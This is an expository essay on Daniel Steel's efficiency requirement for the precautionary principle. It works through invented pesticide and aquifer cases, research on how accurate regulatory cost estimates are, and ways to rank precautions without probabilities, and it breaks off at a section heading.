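# Steel's efficiency requirement: choosing the less costly precaution when probabilities are unreliable

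## What Steel's efficiency requirement says

Daniel Steel's efficiency requirement is a rule for choosing between precautions: "among those precautions that can be consistently recommended, the less costly should be preferred." Steel proposed it in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) as part of a general account of the precautionary principle, the idea in environmental law and policy that a lack of scientific proof does not excuse a government from acting against a serious threat.

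Steel's efficiency requirement addresses a common problem for regulators. An activity may do grave damage, nobody understands the damage well enough to give it a reliable probability, and more than one countermeasure is available. A regulator worried about a pesticide could ban it, phase it out, confine it to greenhouses or put a warning on the label. Regulators who agree that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing must still choose among these options. Steel gives the example of arsenic in drinking water. A government that has decided to limit it must still decide whether the limit should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion.

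### Where cost enters the principle

Two wordings of the precautionary principle recur throughout the literature, and they treat cost differently. The better known is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. Under it, governments that face a threat of grave or permanent damage may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. Some 35 people from North America and Europe, including scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, wrote the other at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Their statement does not mention cost. It calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, and calls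 for examining the full range of alternatives, including no action.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces the Rio and Wingspread texts and treats Rio as the weaker claim, since it only removes an excuse for inaction, while Wingspread puts more emphasis on the duty to act. Stefánsson (2019), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, similarly contrasts Rio with a stronger formulation by the risk researcher Terje Aven, which does not limit the required precautions to cost-effective ones.

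Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration supports only cost-effective measures, however grave the threat. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner also makes low cost a condition. As Steel summarises his proposal, precaution is called for when nobody knows anything about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to avert catastrophe, every alternative may end in catastrophe, and the precaution costs very little. Steel objects that these conditions make the decision easy, because many decision rules that usually disagree will agree there. The case therefore gives little guidance when the precaution is expensive or its success is doubtful, and critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein respond that real environmental policy mostly involves hard trade-offs.

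Steel considers cost only after establishing which precautions qualify. If two or more do, his efficiency requirement is to choose the least costly.

### Risk, uncertainty and scientific uncertainty

Decision theorists distinguish between risk, uncertainty and ignorance, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines by how much a decision-maker knows about what an action will bring. Under *risk*, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, as an insurer with decades of fire records can. Under *uncertainty*, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes, but their probabilities are missing, partial or imprecise. Under *ignorance*, the decision-maker doesn't know all the possible outcomes.

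Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, reports three cases of ignorance in environmental policy, taken from the policy researchers Andy Stirling and David Gee: the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, the link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal human brain disease, and the discovery that some chemicals disrupt hormones. In each case, nobody had identified the effect as a possibility, so the problem was more than a missing probability. Stirling and Gee think the precautionary principle plays its decisive role in just these conditions.

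Steel does not tie the principle to any one of the three categories. According to Boyer's *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Steel defines scientific uncertainty as the lack of a model whose "predictive validity for the task in question" has strong empirical support. This is a matter of degree and does not depend on whether someone can produce a probability. An elaborate simulation may put the chance of a fishery's collapse at 3 per cent, but if nobody has checked that kind of simulation against real fisheries, the figure does little to reduce scientific uncertainty. Conversely, a biologist may have a rough sense that collapse is unlikely without being able to defend any figure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an advantage of Steel's approach is that it accommodates this middle ground, where people typically know something about likelihoods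 but not enough to give meaningful precise probabilities.

The words "for the task in question" matter for efficiency because there can be scientific uncertainty about a harm but not about the cost of preventing it. An agricultural economist may have a well-tested model of what it costs farmers to give up a pesticide, while no ecologist has a comparable model of what the pesticide does to wild bees. A rule that ranks precautions by cost can then use the economist's model. When the costs are as poorly understood as the harm, the ranking is based on much less information.

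### Steel's three parts

Steel designed his account to answer what he calls the dilemma objection. Critics say that the precautionary principle can be read weakly or strongly, and is useless either way. On the weak reading, uncertainty does not justify inaction against serious threats, which no reasonable person would deny. On the strong reading, every serious and scientifically plausible hazard calls for precaution, but regulations carry hazards too, so the principle forbids the same steps it prescribes.

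Steel considers several earlier replies and finds them inadequate. One sets a minimum standard of evidence so that far-fetched dangers never trigger the principle, but the contradiction returns as soon as a precaution's side effects meet the same standard. Another comes from the philosopher Per Sandin, who uses the example of doctors giving surgical patients antibiotics as a precaution. Sandin argues that the relevant danger in that setting is infection, and that the evolution of resistant bacteria belongs to a different discussion. Steel sees no justification for leaving a plausible and significant harm out of the decision, and he adds that doing so supports critics who say that people fixate on one threat at a time.

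Steel's own reply has three parts. The most basic is the Meta-Precautionary Principle, under which people facing a serious environmental threat should not treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. It is "meta" because it restricts the rules people use to pick policies and does not itself pick one. It excludes rules that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. Steel thinks cost-benefit analysis can be criticised on this ground when it is the only test.

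Steel next describes what he calls a version of the principle, which recommends a precaution when the possible harm is bad enough (the harm condition) and the evidence for it is good enough (the knowledge condition). He treats both conditions and the precaution as adjustable. One version would ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. Another would require some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and would then replace the activity with an alternative if that is feasible. The version that Boyer describes as a favoured one applies when a scientifically plausible mechanism exists by which an activity can lead to a catastrophe. The activity should then be "phased out or significantly restricted". Many policies count as significant restrictions, so even people who accept this version and agree that it applies can find that several policies fit it.

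The remaining part is proportionality, roughly the idea that the aggressiveness of a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. International lawyers had long used the term, and defenders of the principle had cited it as proof that precaution need not mean prohibition. Steel agrees that proportionality is key to resolving the dilemma but finds the usual formulations too vague to show how, so he defines it through two narrower requirements, consistency and efficiency.

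### Consistency filters, efficiency chooses

The consistency requirement is that a precaution must not be "recommended against by the same version" of the precautionary principle that justified it. One of Steel's examples is a carbon tax. He regards climate change as potentially catastrophic because it could severely harm many millions of people. The tax also has costs, but he cites estimates of 1 to 3.5 per cent of world output by 2050 and sees little basis for calling that an economic catastrophe. A version that takes catastrophe as its harm condition can therefore recommend the tax without also recommending against it. Steel mentions preventive war as a possible contrast. If no version could consistently recommend the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, then the precautionary principle could not justify it.

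The efficiency requirement applies only to precautions that pass this test. For example, suppose toxicologists identify a plausible mechanism by which a pesticide could wipe out a region's wild pollinators, and the regulator adopts the version of the precautionary principle that calls for phasing out or significantly restricting the activity. Four measures are under discussion.

| Measure | Does the version recommend it? | Does the same version count against it? | Cost |
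|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | No, it restricts very little | No | $2 million |
| Immediate ban, in mid-season and with no substitute | Yes | Yes, crop failure could plausibly lead to famine | $900 million |
| Withdrawal before the next flowering season | Yes | No | $400 million |
| Sealed greenhouses only, from the same date | Yes | No | $150 million |

The label is not the kind of precaution that the version requires, and the immediate ban fails the consistency requirement. The two remaining measures both keep the pesticide away from wild pollinators from the same date, and the efficiency requirement favours the greenhouses.

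The order of these steps matters. If the regulator had sorted the list by cost first, it would have chosen the label, at $2 million. Under Steel's sequence, low cost never qualifies a measure for the list, and high cost alone is never a reason to do nothing, only a reason to choose another measure that qualifies.

Both requirements also presuppose a version of the precautionary principle. In *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, a review essay on the book, Munthe (2015) stresses that they test a precautionary action given some version of the principle, not the version itself. He therefore objects that proportionality cannot settle which version to adopt. So the efficiency requirement applies only to comparisons among measures that the same version recommends. A regulator who finds the greenhouses too expensive cannot appeal to efficiency to switch to a laxer version under which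 the label would be enough.

### The limit on delay

A rule that favours the cheaper precaution encourages the familiar tactic of delaying action by disputing the estimates. In the pesticide case, a growers' association might dispute the $150 million figure and call for a two-year study. When the study is finished, someone else might dispute its assumptions. Each objection is reasonable on its own, but the pesticide remains in use while they are being resolved.

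Steel holds that the Meta-Precautionary Principle governs how people apply proportionality. He says explicitly that, as a result, comparisons of the relative efficiency of policies should not make "scientific uncertainty grounds for continual delay". A regulator may investigate costs but may not postpone every qualifying precaution until the cost figures are beyond dispute. One way to comply is to adopt whichever measure looks less costly on present evidence and revise the choice if better figures become available.

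The word "continual" leaves some leeway. Steel is hardly thinking of a month spent checking an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of five. But he sets no deadline, so deciding when to stop comparing takes further judgment.

### "Less costly" and "least costly"

Steel wrote that the *less* costly precaution should be *preferred*, but reviewers and encyclopedists usually restate the requirement in a stronger form. In Munthe's paraphrase, "the least costly should be chosen" among the consistent measures that a version of the precautionary principle recommends, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses almost the same words. The two wordings often lead to the same choice. If the regulator has a complete list of qualifying precautions and can rank them all by cost, preferring the less costly of each pair leads to the least costly of all.

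The two wordings can give different results when some costs are poorly known. Suppose that a third measure, a programme to breed resistant crops, also qualifies in the pesticide case and could cost anywhere from $50 million to $2 billion. Steel's comparative wording still favours greenhouses over withdrawal, whatever the breeding programme costs. But under the superlative wording, nobody can identify the least costly measure until the programme's cost is better known. A regulator who took the superlative literally would have a continuing reason to commission more research, which is the kind of delay that the Meta-Precautionary Principle forbids. The comparative wording therefore fits better with the rest of Steel's account.

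"Preferred" is also weaker than "chosen". Steel distinguishes what the precautionary principle recommends in a given context from whether people in that context ought to follow it. A preference based on cost is part of what the principle recommends. A government could accept that the greenhouses are the more efficient precaution and still choose withdrawal because, for example, the greenhouse rule would bankrupt small farms and spare large ones. That looks like a breach of the requirement under the superlative paraphrase, but under Steel's wording it can mean that another consideration outweighed the preference.

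The comparative reading is closer to the text and requires less information, which is an important advantage when reliable information is scarce. But one clause in an introductory chapter is limited evidence, and Munthe may have seen no difference between his phrase and Steel's.

### What the requirement is for

Steel presents consistency and efficiency together, but they answer different objections. Consistency alone answers the charge that the precautionary principle contradicts itself. Without efficiency, a precaution that passes the consistency test would still not be self-defeating, but the account would give no reason to reject a $400 million measure where a $150 million one would do as well. Munthe accordingly reads efficiency as the answer to a separate objection, that the principle is bound to prescribe unacceptable additional risks or opportunity costs, meaning the value of what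 people could otherwise have done with the same resources.

The efficiency requirement only partly answers that objection. It counts against paying more when a cheaper precaution also qualifies, but it doesn't limit how much a precaution may cost. If only one precaution qualifies, there is nothing to compare it with, and the measure stands whether it costs a million dollars or a hundred billion. The only limit comes from the consistency requirement, and it is very high. When a version of the principle has catastrophe as its harm condition, consistency counts against a precaution only if the precaution might itself be catastrophic. A wide range of costs are neither wasteful nor catastrophic, but painful and unavoidable if the precaution is to be taken at all. A critic who thinks the principle is too expensive is probably worried about those costs.

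Steel can reply that the versions of the precautionary principle are adjustable. A milder harm condition would cover more of the side effects of regulation, and a milder recommended precaution would allow less costly measures. The reply is fair, but it makes the decision depend more on the choice of version than on efficiency. Boyer similarly concludes that Steel's account as a whole is not a decision rule that people could apply without discussion and value judgments.

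## Fixing the aim and counting the costs

In the pesticide case, sorting by cost first would have selected the warning label. This problem is general because a measure that does almost nothing is usually cheap, and it easily passes the consistency test because it has almost no side effects. Read on its own, the efficiency requirement would favour useless measures over useful ones.

Regulators therefore have to decide what a precaution must achieve before they ask what it costs. In this report, the *protection target* is the result that every precaution in a comparison must achieve. The term is not Steel's, but applying his requirement gives sensible results only once someone has set such a target.

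### Where a target can come from

The obvious place to find the aim is in the wording of the principle, since each version names a recommended precaution. A regulator then needs only that wording and an understanding of what each measure does. But some versions are much more specific than others. Of Steel's two sample versions, one calls for a ban, which leaves little to compare, and the other calls for a substitute "if feasible," which allows any feasible substitute. Under the version from the pesticide case, which Boyer-Kassem also quotes, it is unclear whether letting a factory use a chemical only on weekdays would count as a significant restriction.

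Regulators could instead compare only measures that protect equally well. They would need to know that the protection is equal, but not how large it is. Restricting the pesticide to greenhouses and withdrawing it both keep it away from wild pollinators, so they protect pollinators equally whatever the pesticide does to them. This helps when nobody can put a probability on the harm. But the method only sorts measures into groups. Regulators could compare labels with posters, or one kind of ban with another, but would have no basis for choosing between the groups. They would also need a separate way to compare measures that differ slightly in protection.

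A third possibility, common in pollution policy, is to compare cost per unit of protection, such as dollars per tonne of emissions avoided. This requires measuring the protection, and the result can be very sensitive to that measurement. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) gives the example of a hypothetical rule for 100 plants. Each plant emits 100 units of pollution a day and must cut that to 25, at a cost of $200,000 per plant. The industry spends $20 million to remove 7,500 units, or roughly $2,700 a unit. If each plant had really been emitting only 50 units, the same spending would remove 2,500 units, and the cost per unit would triple to $8,000.

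The option closest to Steel's text is to take the target from the version of the precautionary principle being applied. Equal protection then means only that all measures that meet the target count as equal when their costs are compared. Cost per unit is the least suitable of the three options under scientific uncertainty, because it depends on the quantities that are missing.

### An invented example: the solvent and the aquifer

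In an invented case, a factory that is the only supplier of a vital drug stands above an aquifer that provides a city's drinking water. The factory uses an industrial solvent that can leak from its storage tanks into the ground, a route engineers know well from similar sites. Chemists have also described a plausible but unconfirmed mechanism by which vapour from the workshop could sink into the soil and dissolve in the groundwater. Serious contamination would make the water undrinkable for decades.

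| Option | Cost (millions of euros) | Leak route (known) | Vapour route (unconfirmed) | Passes the consistency test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning labels | 1 | Open | Open | Yes |
| Double-lined tanks | 8 to 12 | Closed | Open | Yes |
| Substitute solvent | 10 to 20 | Closed | Closed | Yes |
| Immediate closure | 200 | Closed | Closed | No, patients would lose their only supply of the drug |

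If the target is to block the known route, both the tanks and the substitute meet it. The efficiency requirement favours the tanks because their cost range is lower at both ends, although the two ranges overlap. If the target is to block every plausible route, only the substitute meets it and passes the consistency test, so there are no other options to compare on efficiency. If the target is only to make contamination less likely, the labels also meet it, and efficiency favours them because they cost the least, at €1 million.

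Comparing cost per unit would not avoid the problem. Suppose the tanks prevent a leak of 1,000 litres a year, and the labels make workers careful enough to prevent 200 litres of it. The labels then cost €5,000 for each litre of annual leakage prevented, and the tanks cost €8,000 to €12,000. The labels look like better value even though 800 litres a year still reach the ground. The substitute's rank depends on how much the vapour route carries, which nobody knows. If that route carries nothing, the substitute costs €10,000 to €20,000 a litre and comes last. If it carries 3,000 litres a year, the cost falls to between €2,500 and €5,000, and the substitute is at least as good value as the labels.

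Setting a target also means deciding at what point the protection must take effect. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, distinguish abstaining from a risky activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, and arranging in advance to repair it. In the solvent case, the waterworks could install filters to remove the solvent before anyone drank it. The filters would meet a target of clean tap water but not one of a clean aquifer. Turner and Hartzell point out that protecting human health and protecting the environment can call for different measures, so a target that includes both may need to rank them.

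They also raise a difficulty for any rule that asks for cost-effective precautions. The less evidence it takes to trigger the principle, the less anyone may know about which precautions work, let alone which works most cheaply. The solvent case suggests that removing the source of a danger can meet a demanding target even when very little is known about how the danger causes harm. Engineers must understand a route to know that a tank lining blocks it, but a substitute takes the old solvent off the site, so it blocks every route, including any that nobody has thought of. Where no measure removes the source, the objection is much stronger, because the regulator may be unable to say which measures meet the target at all.

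### Munthe's objection: who sets the price of precaution?

The efficiency requirement gives no reason to choose one of the solvent targets over another. Munthe argues more generally that there are "innumerable ways" to set the harm and knowledge conditions of a version of the precautionary principle, and that the resulting precautions can differ radically even if all are proportionate in Steel's sense. They can also differ greatly in what he calls the "price of precaution", roughly what people give up for safety.

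In the solvent case, this price depends largely on the knowledge condition. A version triggered only by confirmed routes would cost €8 million to €12 million, and one triggered by any plausible mechanism would cost €10 million to €20 million. One triggered by any conceivable route, including routes by which the substitute itself might do harm, could require moving the factory off the aquifer. All three could satisfy consistency and efficiency. Munthe concludes that Steel cannot get the decision rule he wants without taking up the ethical questions he tries to avoid, such as how grave and how well supported a threat must be to justify a given sacrifice.

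Steel's best reply is that regulators are not free to pick any version they like, because the Meta-Precautionary Principle and proportionality both bear on the choice. He says regulators should avoid versions "that turn scientific uncertainty into paralysis". Aiming to block only the known route looks vulnerable on this ground, since it leaves the vapour route open only because nobody has confirmed it. A version that recommends only immediate closure cannot justify any measure here, because closure fails the consistency test. Rejecting both leaves the regulator with the substitute.

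The reply is good, but a regulator who installs double-lined tanks can fairly say that this is not inaction. Whether the Meta-Precautionary Principle counts against the tanks depends on how finely people divide threats. The regulator has acted on the threat of aquifer contamination, but has done nothing about contamination by vapour if that is a separate threat. The finer division suits the principle's purpose better, since under the coarser one even the warning labels would count as action. But it also requires a response to every new plausible mechanism, so the burden of precaution comes to depend heavily on what counts as plausible.

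Munthe would also object to rejecting a version of the precautionary principle because it is inconsistent. In his view, a version that can never justify any measure has no practical effect but is not refuted, like a moral rule against needlessly torturing unicorns. Steel can accept this, because a regulator protecting an aquifer needs a rule that can justify some measures.

Steel's reply therefore narrows the range of acceptable targets, in an easy case perhaps to one. It does not establish how bad a harm must be to warrant precaution or how much evidence makes a mechanism plausible. Munthe is right that efficiency cannot answer those questions, because it applies only after they are settled. A regulator should defend the choice of target separately from the choice of precaution, preferably before anyone has seen what the precautions would cost.

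### What counts as a cost

Once we count opportunity costs, the price of a new tank is only part of the cost of a precaution. The working paper by Harrington and colleagues lists the costs of environmental regulation and shows which ones US agencies typically include in their advance estimates. The table below gives some of the categories, with examples from the solvent case.

| Kind of cost | Illustration | Do agencies count it in advance? |
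|---|---|---|
| Equipment and running costs | New pumps and a dearer solvent | Yes |
| Government monitoring and enforcement | Inspections of the factory | Rarely |
| Disrupted production | Lost output during the changeover | No |
| Effects on workers' health | The substitute irritates the lungs | Sometimes |
| Discouraged investment | The company cancels a new production line | No |
| Unemployment and plant closures | A supplier of the old solvent shuts down | Sometimes |

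Nobody knows what the missing items add up to. Harrington and colleagues cite models of the whole US economy in which the long-run social costs of regulation exceed direct compliance spending by 30 to 50 per cent, but they warn that nobody has tested such models against real outcomes. Other researchers have estimated how much a firm's total costs rise for each dollar it reports spending on pollution control. One study of the steel industry found figures as high as $12, while another, covering 11 industries, found 80 cents, which would mean pollution control brought savings elsewhere in production.

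Some precautions also bring savings, which count as negative costs. Leaving them out can make a precaution look more expensive than it is. Computerised fuel injection helped cars meet emission standards and also improved their fuel economy. A US rule on lead in drinking water was expected to cut maintenance costs by reducing mineral deposits in pipes.

A fair comparison requires listing the same kinds of cost for every option. If the €10 million to €20 million for the substitute includes lost output and the €8 million to €12 million for the tanks does not, the two ranges are a poor guide to which measure costs less. Some costs may have no agreed price, but they still belong on the list.

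The cost of a precaution also includes the benefits it forgoes. As Turner and Hartzell put it, "Even abstinence has a cost." They give the example of genetically modified crops, which supporters expect to help relieve hunger in poorer countries. If they are right, the cost of a ban includes the hunger the crops would have relieved, even if nobody loses money. Damage that a precaution fails to prevent is not part of its cost. If the factory installs the tanks and vapour later ruins the aquifer, that loss is a failure of protection and should be addressed when setting the target. Adding it to the cost of the tanks would require an estimate of how likely contamination by vapour is, which the regulator lacks.

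Steel's requirement does not specify for whom a precaution should be less costly. Turner and Hartzell find a similar gap in the Wingspread statement, which calls for precautionary measures without specifying who should take or pay for them. They try assigning the duty to whoever carries out or contributes to the potentially harmful activity, but find "contributes" too vague because it might cover shoppers who unknowingly buy genetically modified food.

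The most sensible reading of "less costly" is the total cost to everyone. Otherwise a company could make a precaution count as less costly by shifting the cost to someone else. Filters at the waterworks, for example, would cost the factory nothing, but the city's water customers would pay for them. The total doesn't show who pays, so a regulator needs a second list showing how much of the cost falls on the company, its workers, its patients and the city. That list doesn't change which measure is less costly, but it may give the regulator a reason to choose a more costly one, which Steel's word "preferred" seems to allow.

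### When a side effect disqualifies a measure

In Steel's procedure, a precaution's side effects can either make it fail the consistency test or add to its cost. His definitions imply a way to tell which. If a side effect meets both the harm condition and the knowledge condition of the version of the precautionary principle in use, that version recommends against the precaution, so the precaution fails the test. If the side effect fails either condition, it counts as a cost.

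Suppose the version in the solvent case applies to any plausible mechanism for a public health catastrophe. Closing the factory meets both conditions because it would cut off a vital drug. If the substitute irritates the lungs of forty workers, that harm counts as a cost, however good the evidence, because it is not a catastrophe. The substitute fails the consistency test if chemists find a plausible mechanism by which it breaks down into something that poisons the aquifer, but a mere guess that it might do so is not enough. The regulator could note the guess beside the cost figures, but this version would also ignore an equally unsupported guess about the original solvent.

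The harm condition determines whether a side effect counts as a cost or can rule out a measure. Harrington and colleagues mention pesticide regulations that led farmers to switch to compounds that were less persistent in the environment but more acutely toxic. The danger to farm workers would be a cost if the harm condition covered only irreversible environmental damage, but it could rule out the regulation if the condition covered serious harm to human health. A very low harm condition would disqualify nearly every measure, while a very high one would make nearly every side effect a cost.

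Ordinary expenses can also make a precaution inconsistent if they are large enough, as with a ruinous carbon tax. But no side effect should count twice, so a regulator who rejects the substitute as inconsistent because of the lung irritation should not also count the irritation as a cost.

### How accurate are advance cost estimates?

Regulators have to compare costs before anyone has paid them. A fair amount of research, mostly from the United States, has examined how cost forecasts turn out. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared advance estimates with later assessments for 28 rules, most of them from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The advance estimate of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. The earlier working paper version counted an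 estimate as accurate if the later figure fell within the estimate's stated error bounds or within 25 per cent of the estimate.

Part of the explanation is that people find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. The working paper gives an extreme example. When US officials set a limit for the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they expected farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers adapted and had to destroy only three.

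But a low total cost can mean that a rule achieved less than planned. Harrington and colleagues found that estimates of cost *per unit* for EPA and OSHA rules were often accurate, and were too low about as often as too high. Total costs were below forecast largely because the rules had less effect than expected. Spending under OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens was far below the forecast, mainly because many firms did not fully comply. The reason for a low cost is essential to the efficiency requirement, since a measure that costs little because people ignore it has not met the protection target.

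Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviewed ten surveys of this kind and questioned whether they show any bias. In all ten, overestimates outnumbered underestimates. Simpson argues that unbiased forecasts would produce this pattern if most rules cost somewhat less than average and a few were enormously expensive. He also objects to averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the analyst correctly forecasts the average, 100. The ratio will be either 2 or 2/3, which averages to 4/3, so an unbiased forecast looks a third too high.

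Simpson's own test used 18 regulations with usable figures. If forecasts are unbiased, a line relating later costs to advance estimates should pass through the origin with a slope of one. He found a slope of 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, and an intercept close to zero, so he could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. This does not establish that they were unbiased, particularly as eight of the 18 regulations were Dutch and came from a study that he calls unusually accurate. The size of the individual errors may be more important, as costs ranged from less than a tenth of the estimate to almost five times the estimate.

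Later work has not settled whether advance cost estimates tend to be too high or too low. In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern (2018) reported nine new case studies, in which the estimates were too high in ten comparisons and too low in two. However, nine of the ten overestimates came from two programmes, one setting five efficiency standards for household appliances and the other providing water-treatment loans in four states. One of the two underestimates was for the federal renewable fuel standard, where the price of compliance credits at times exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400 per cent, though the researchers treated that price as an upper bound on the cost.

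Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For 10 of the rules, firms complied differently than the agency had expected. The researchers could judge the direction of error in total cost for only three rules, and they drew no general conclusion about whether the EPA's estimates run high or low. The EPA said that four case studies of its own were too few to support broad conclusions about its cost estimates.

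The table brings together the main counts, including three that Simpson reports from other reviews.

| Review | Comparisons | Estimate too high | Estimate too low | About right or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, total costs | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| US Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| UK study by MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
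| EU study by Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2006 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Morgenstern | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Fraas and colleagues, unit costs | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

These rows are not independent. For example, the Office of Management and Budget took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. Researchers also tend to study rules for which good data exist, such as those for power stations, so the samples may not be typical. The evidence suggests that overestimates are more common than underestimates, but it is much too weak to justify cutting every estimate by a standard percentage.

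The efficiency requirement depends only on how the options rank by cost, so the ranking would be unchanged if every estimate were twice the true cost. Errors that differ between options can change the ranking. Harrington and colleagues found that unit costs were consistently overestimated for rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable permits. They also note that governments tend to underestimate the cost of public construction projects. A comparison between a rule for private firms and a public project, such as filters at the waterworks, could therefore unfairly favour the public project.

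Choosing the lowest estimate also creates an error. Suppose two measures will each cost €10 million, and each estimate is equally likely to be €8 million or €12 million, so that each is right on average. The lower of the two estimates is €8 million three times out of four, so the estimate the regulator picks averages €9 million. The working paper describes this effect, known as the winner's curse, in government contracting. The gap between the chosen estimate and the actual cost grows as the estimates become less certain. A regulator who follows the efficiency requirement should therefore expect the chosen precaution to cost somewhat more than its estimate, unless the estimates tend to be too high.

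Errors in cost estimates affect the choice only when at least two measures meet the target. In the solvent case, if the target is to block the known route, errors in the estimated costs of the tanks and the substitute could reverse the choice. If the target is to block every plausible route, the substitute remains the choice even at €40 million, because no other consistent measure meets that target.

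### Signs of a bad target or a one-sided count

A target is probably too loose if the chosen measure barely reduces the original danger, as with the labels. It is probably too narrow if it names a piece of equipment instead of a result. When the EPA regulated toxic emissions from painting cars, it expected most plants to install expensive equipment to capture them. According to Fraas and colleagues, the firms studied mostly reformulated their paints instead, at much lower cost. A rule requiring the equipment would have prevented this cheaper solution.

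Regulators can also set a target for the wrong result. OSHA expected factories to meet its lead standard by controlling lead in the air, but they relied mainly on protective gear. The gear protected workers, but years later the air in the plants still contained extremely high levels of lead. Whether the standard succeeded depends on whether it was meant to protect workers or to clean the air. The US programme for trading sulphur dioxide permits had a similar problem, because it limited total emissions while the harm depended on where they occurred. Morgenstern describes a study which found that trading moved emissions towards more heavily populated areas in 2002, and estimated that it raised health damage by several billion dollars.

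In counting costs, one warning sign is a saving for one group that becomes an expense for another. The appliance standards in Morgenstern's review led to lower prices than expected, but some owners of front-loading washing machines had mould problems and later received compensation through a legal settlement. Counting only purchase prices would have left out the cost of cleaning, repairs and extra hot water.

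It is also a bad sign if all the figures come from one interested party. Simpson cites a study of 12 regulations in which industry's advance estimates were too high every time, and more than double the later cost in 11 cases. Companies can also have reasons to understate costs. The chemical company DuPont held patents on several promising substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, and Harrington and colleagues suggest it may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain market share.

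## Ranking precautions without probabilities

Cost estimates can be far off, and usually nobody can say how likely a given error is. In many cases a regulator can still tell which precaution is less costly. Decision theorists have several methods for this, some of which require much more knowledge than others. It makes sense to start with the method that requires the least knowledge and add assumptions only when it fails to rank the precautions, because each added assumption may be wrong.

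### Cheaper in every scenario

One option has *scenario dominance* over another if it does at least as well in every scenario considered and better in at least one. To rank precautions this way, a regulator needs to know what each one would cost in each scenario, but not how probable the scenarios are.

In the solvent case, the cost ranges for the tanks and the substitute overlap, but if both ranges reflect the same uncertainty about input prices, the tanks are cheaper whether prices are low or high. If prices are low, the tanks cost €8 million and the substitute €10 million. If prices are high, the tanks cost €12 million and the substitute €20 million. The ranges overlap because the tanks cost more at high prices than the substitute does at low prices, but those two situations cannot occur together.

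Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, distinguishes this test from interval dominance, a cruder test that requires one option's entire range to be better than the other's. Someone who sees only the two ranges has to use interval dominance, which would leave the tanks and the substitute unranked. Regulators should therefore ask for the costs in each scenario.

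The method cannot rank two precautions if their cost order reverses in even one scenario. If the cost of the tanks depends on steel and the cost of the substitute on chemicals, the two costs can move separately. When steel is expensive and chemicals are cheap, the tanks cost 12 and the substitute 10, so neither option dominates. This is true however far-fetched the combination is, unless the regulator has a reason to exclude it.

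Dominance can also mislead when the choice affects which scenario occurs, which Troffaes assumes it does not. Suppose the regulator's decision will bind every factory in the country. Ordering tanks for all of them raises input prices, while ordering the substitute leaves prices low. The regulator is then choosing between tanks at 12 and the substitute at 10, even though tanks are cheaper at any given level of input prices.

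### Likelihoods without numbers

An expert who refuses to assign a probability to a scenario may still be willing to say that it is less likely than another. Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, studied which decisions can be made using such rankings alone. The most natural rule is to prefer whichever option is more likely to turn out better. For example, if the tanks are cheaper under every combination of prices except expensive steel with cheap chemicals, the rule favours the tanks when the regulator thinks that this combination is less likely than all the others together.

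With three or more measures, the rule can produce a circular ranking. In this invented example, measures A, B and C all meet the same protection target, and any two of the three scenarios together are more likely than the third.

| Measure | Cost in scenario 1 | Cost in scenario 2 | Cost in scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 20 |

A is probably cheaper than B, because it costs less in scenarios 1 and 2. B is probably cheaper than C, and C is probably cheaper than A. A regulator who kept switching to the measure that was probably cheaper would never settle on one. Dubois and colleagues construct a similar cycle with six scenarios and compare it to Condorcet's paradox in voting, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

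Dubois and colleagues also examine a rule that avoids such cycles. The user ranks individual scenarios by plausibility. To compare two measures, the user finds the most plausible scenario in which each is cheaper, then chooses the measure whose scenario is more plausible. Suppose one measure costs 9 and another 10 in the most plausible scenario, but 400 and 12 in the next. The rule favours the first measure, which saves 1 at the risk of losing 388. If the two scenarios are equally plausible, the measures tie. They conclude that the method tends to be either very indecisive or very risky. Both faults arise because the rule ignores how large the differences in cost are.

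### Ranges of probability

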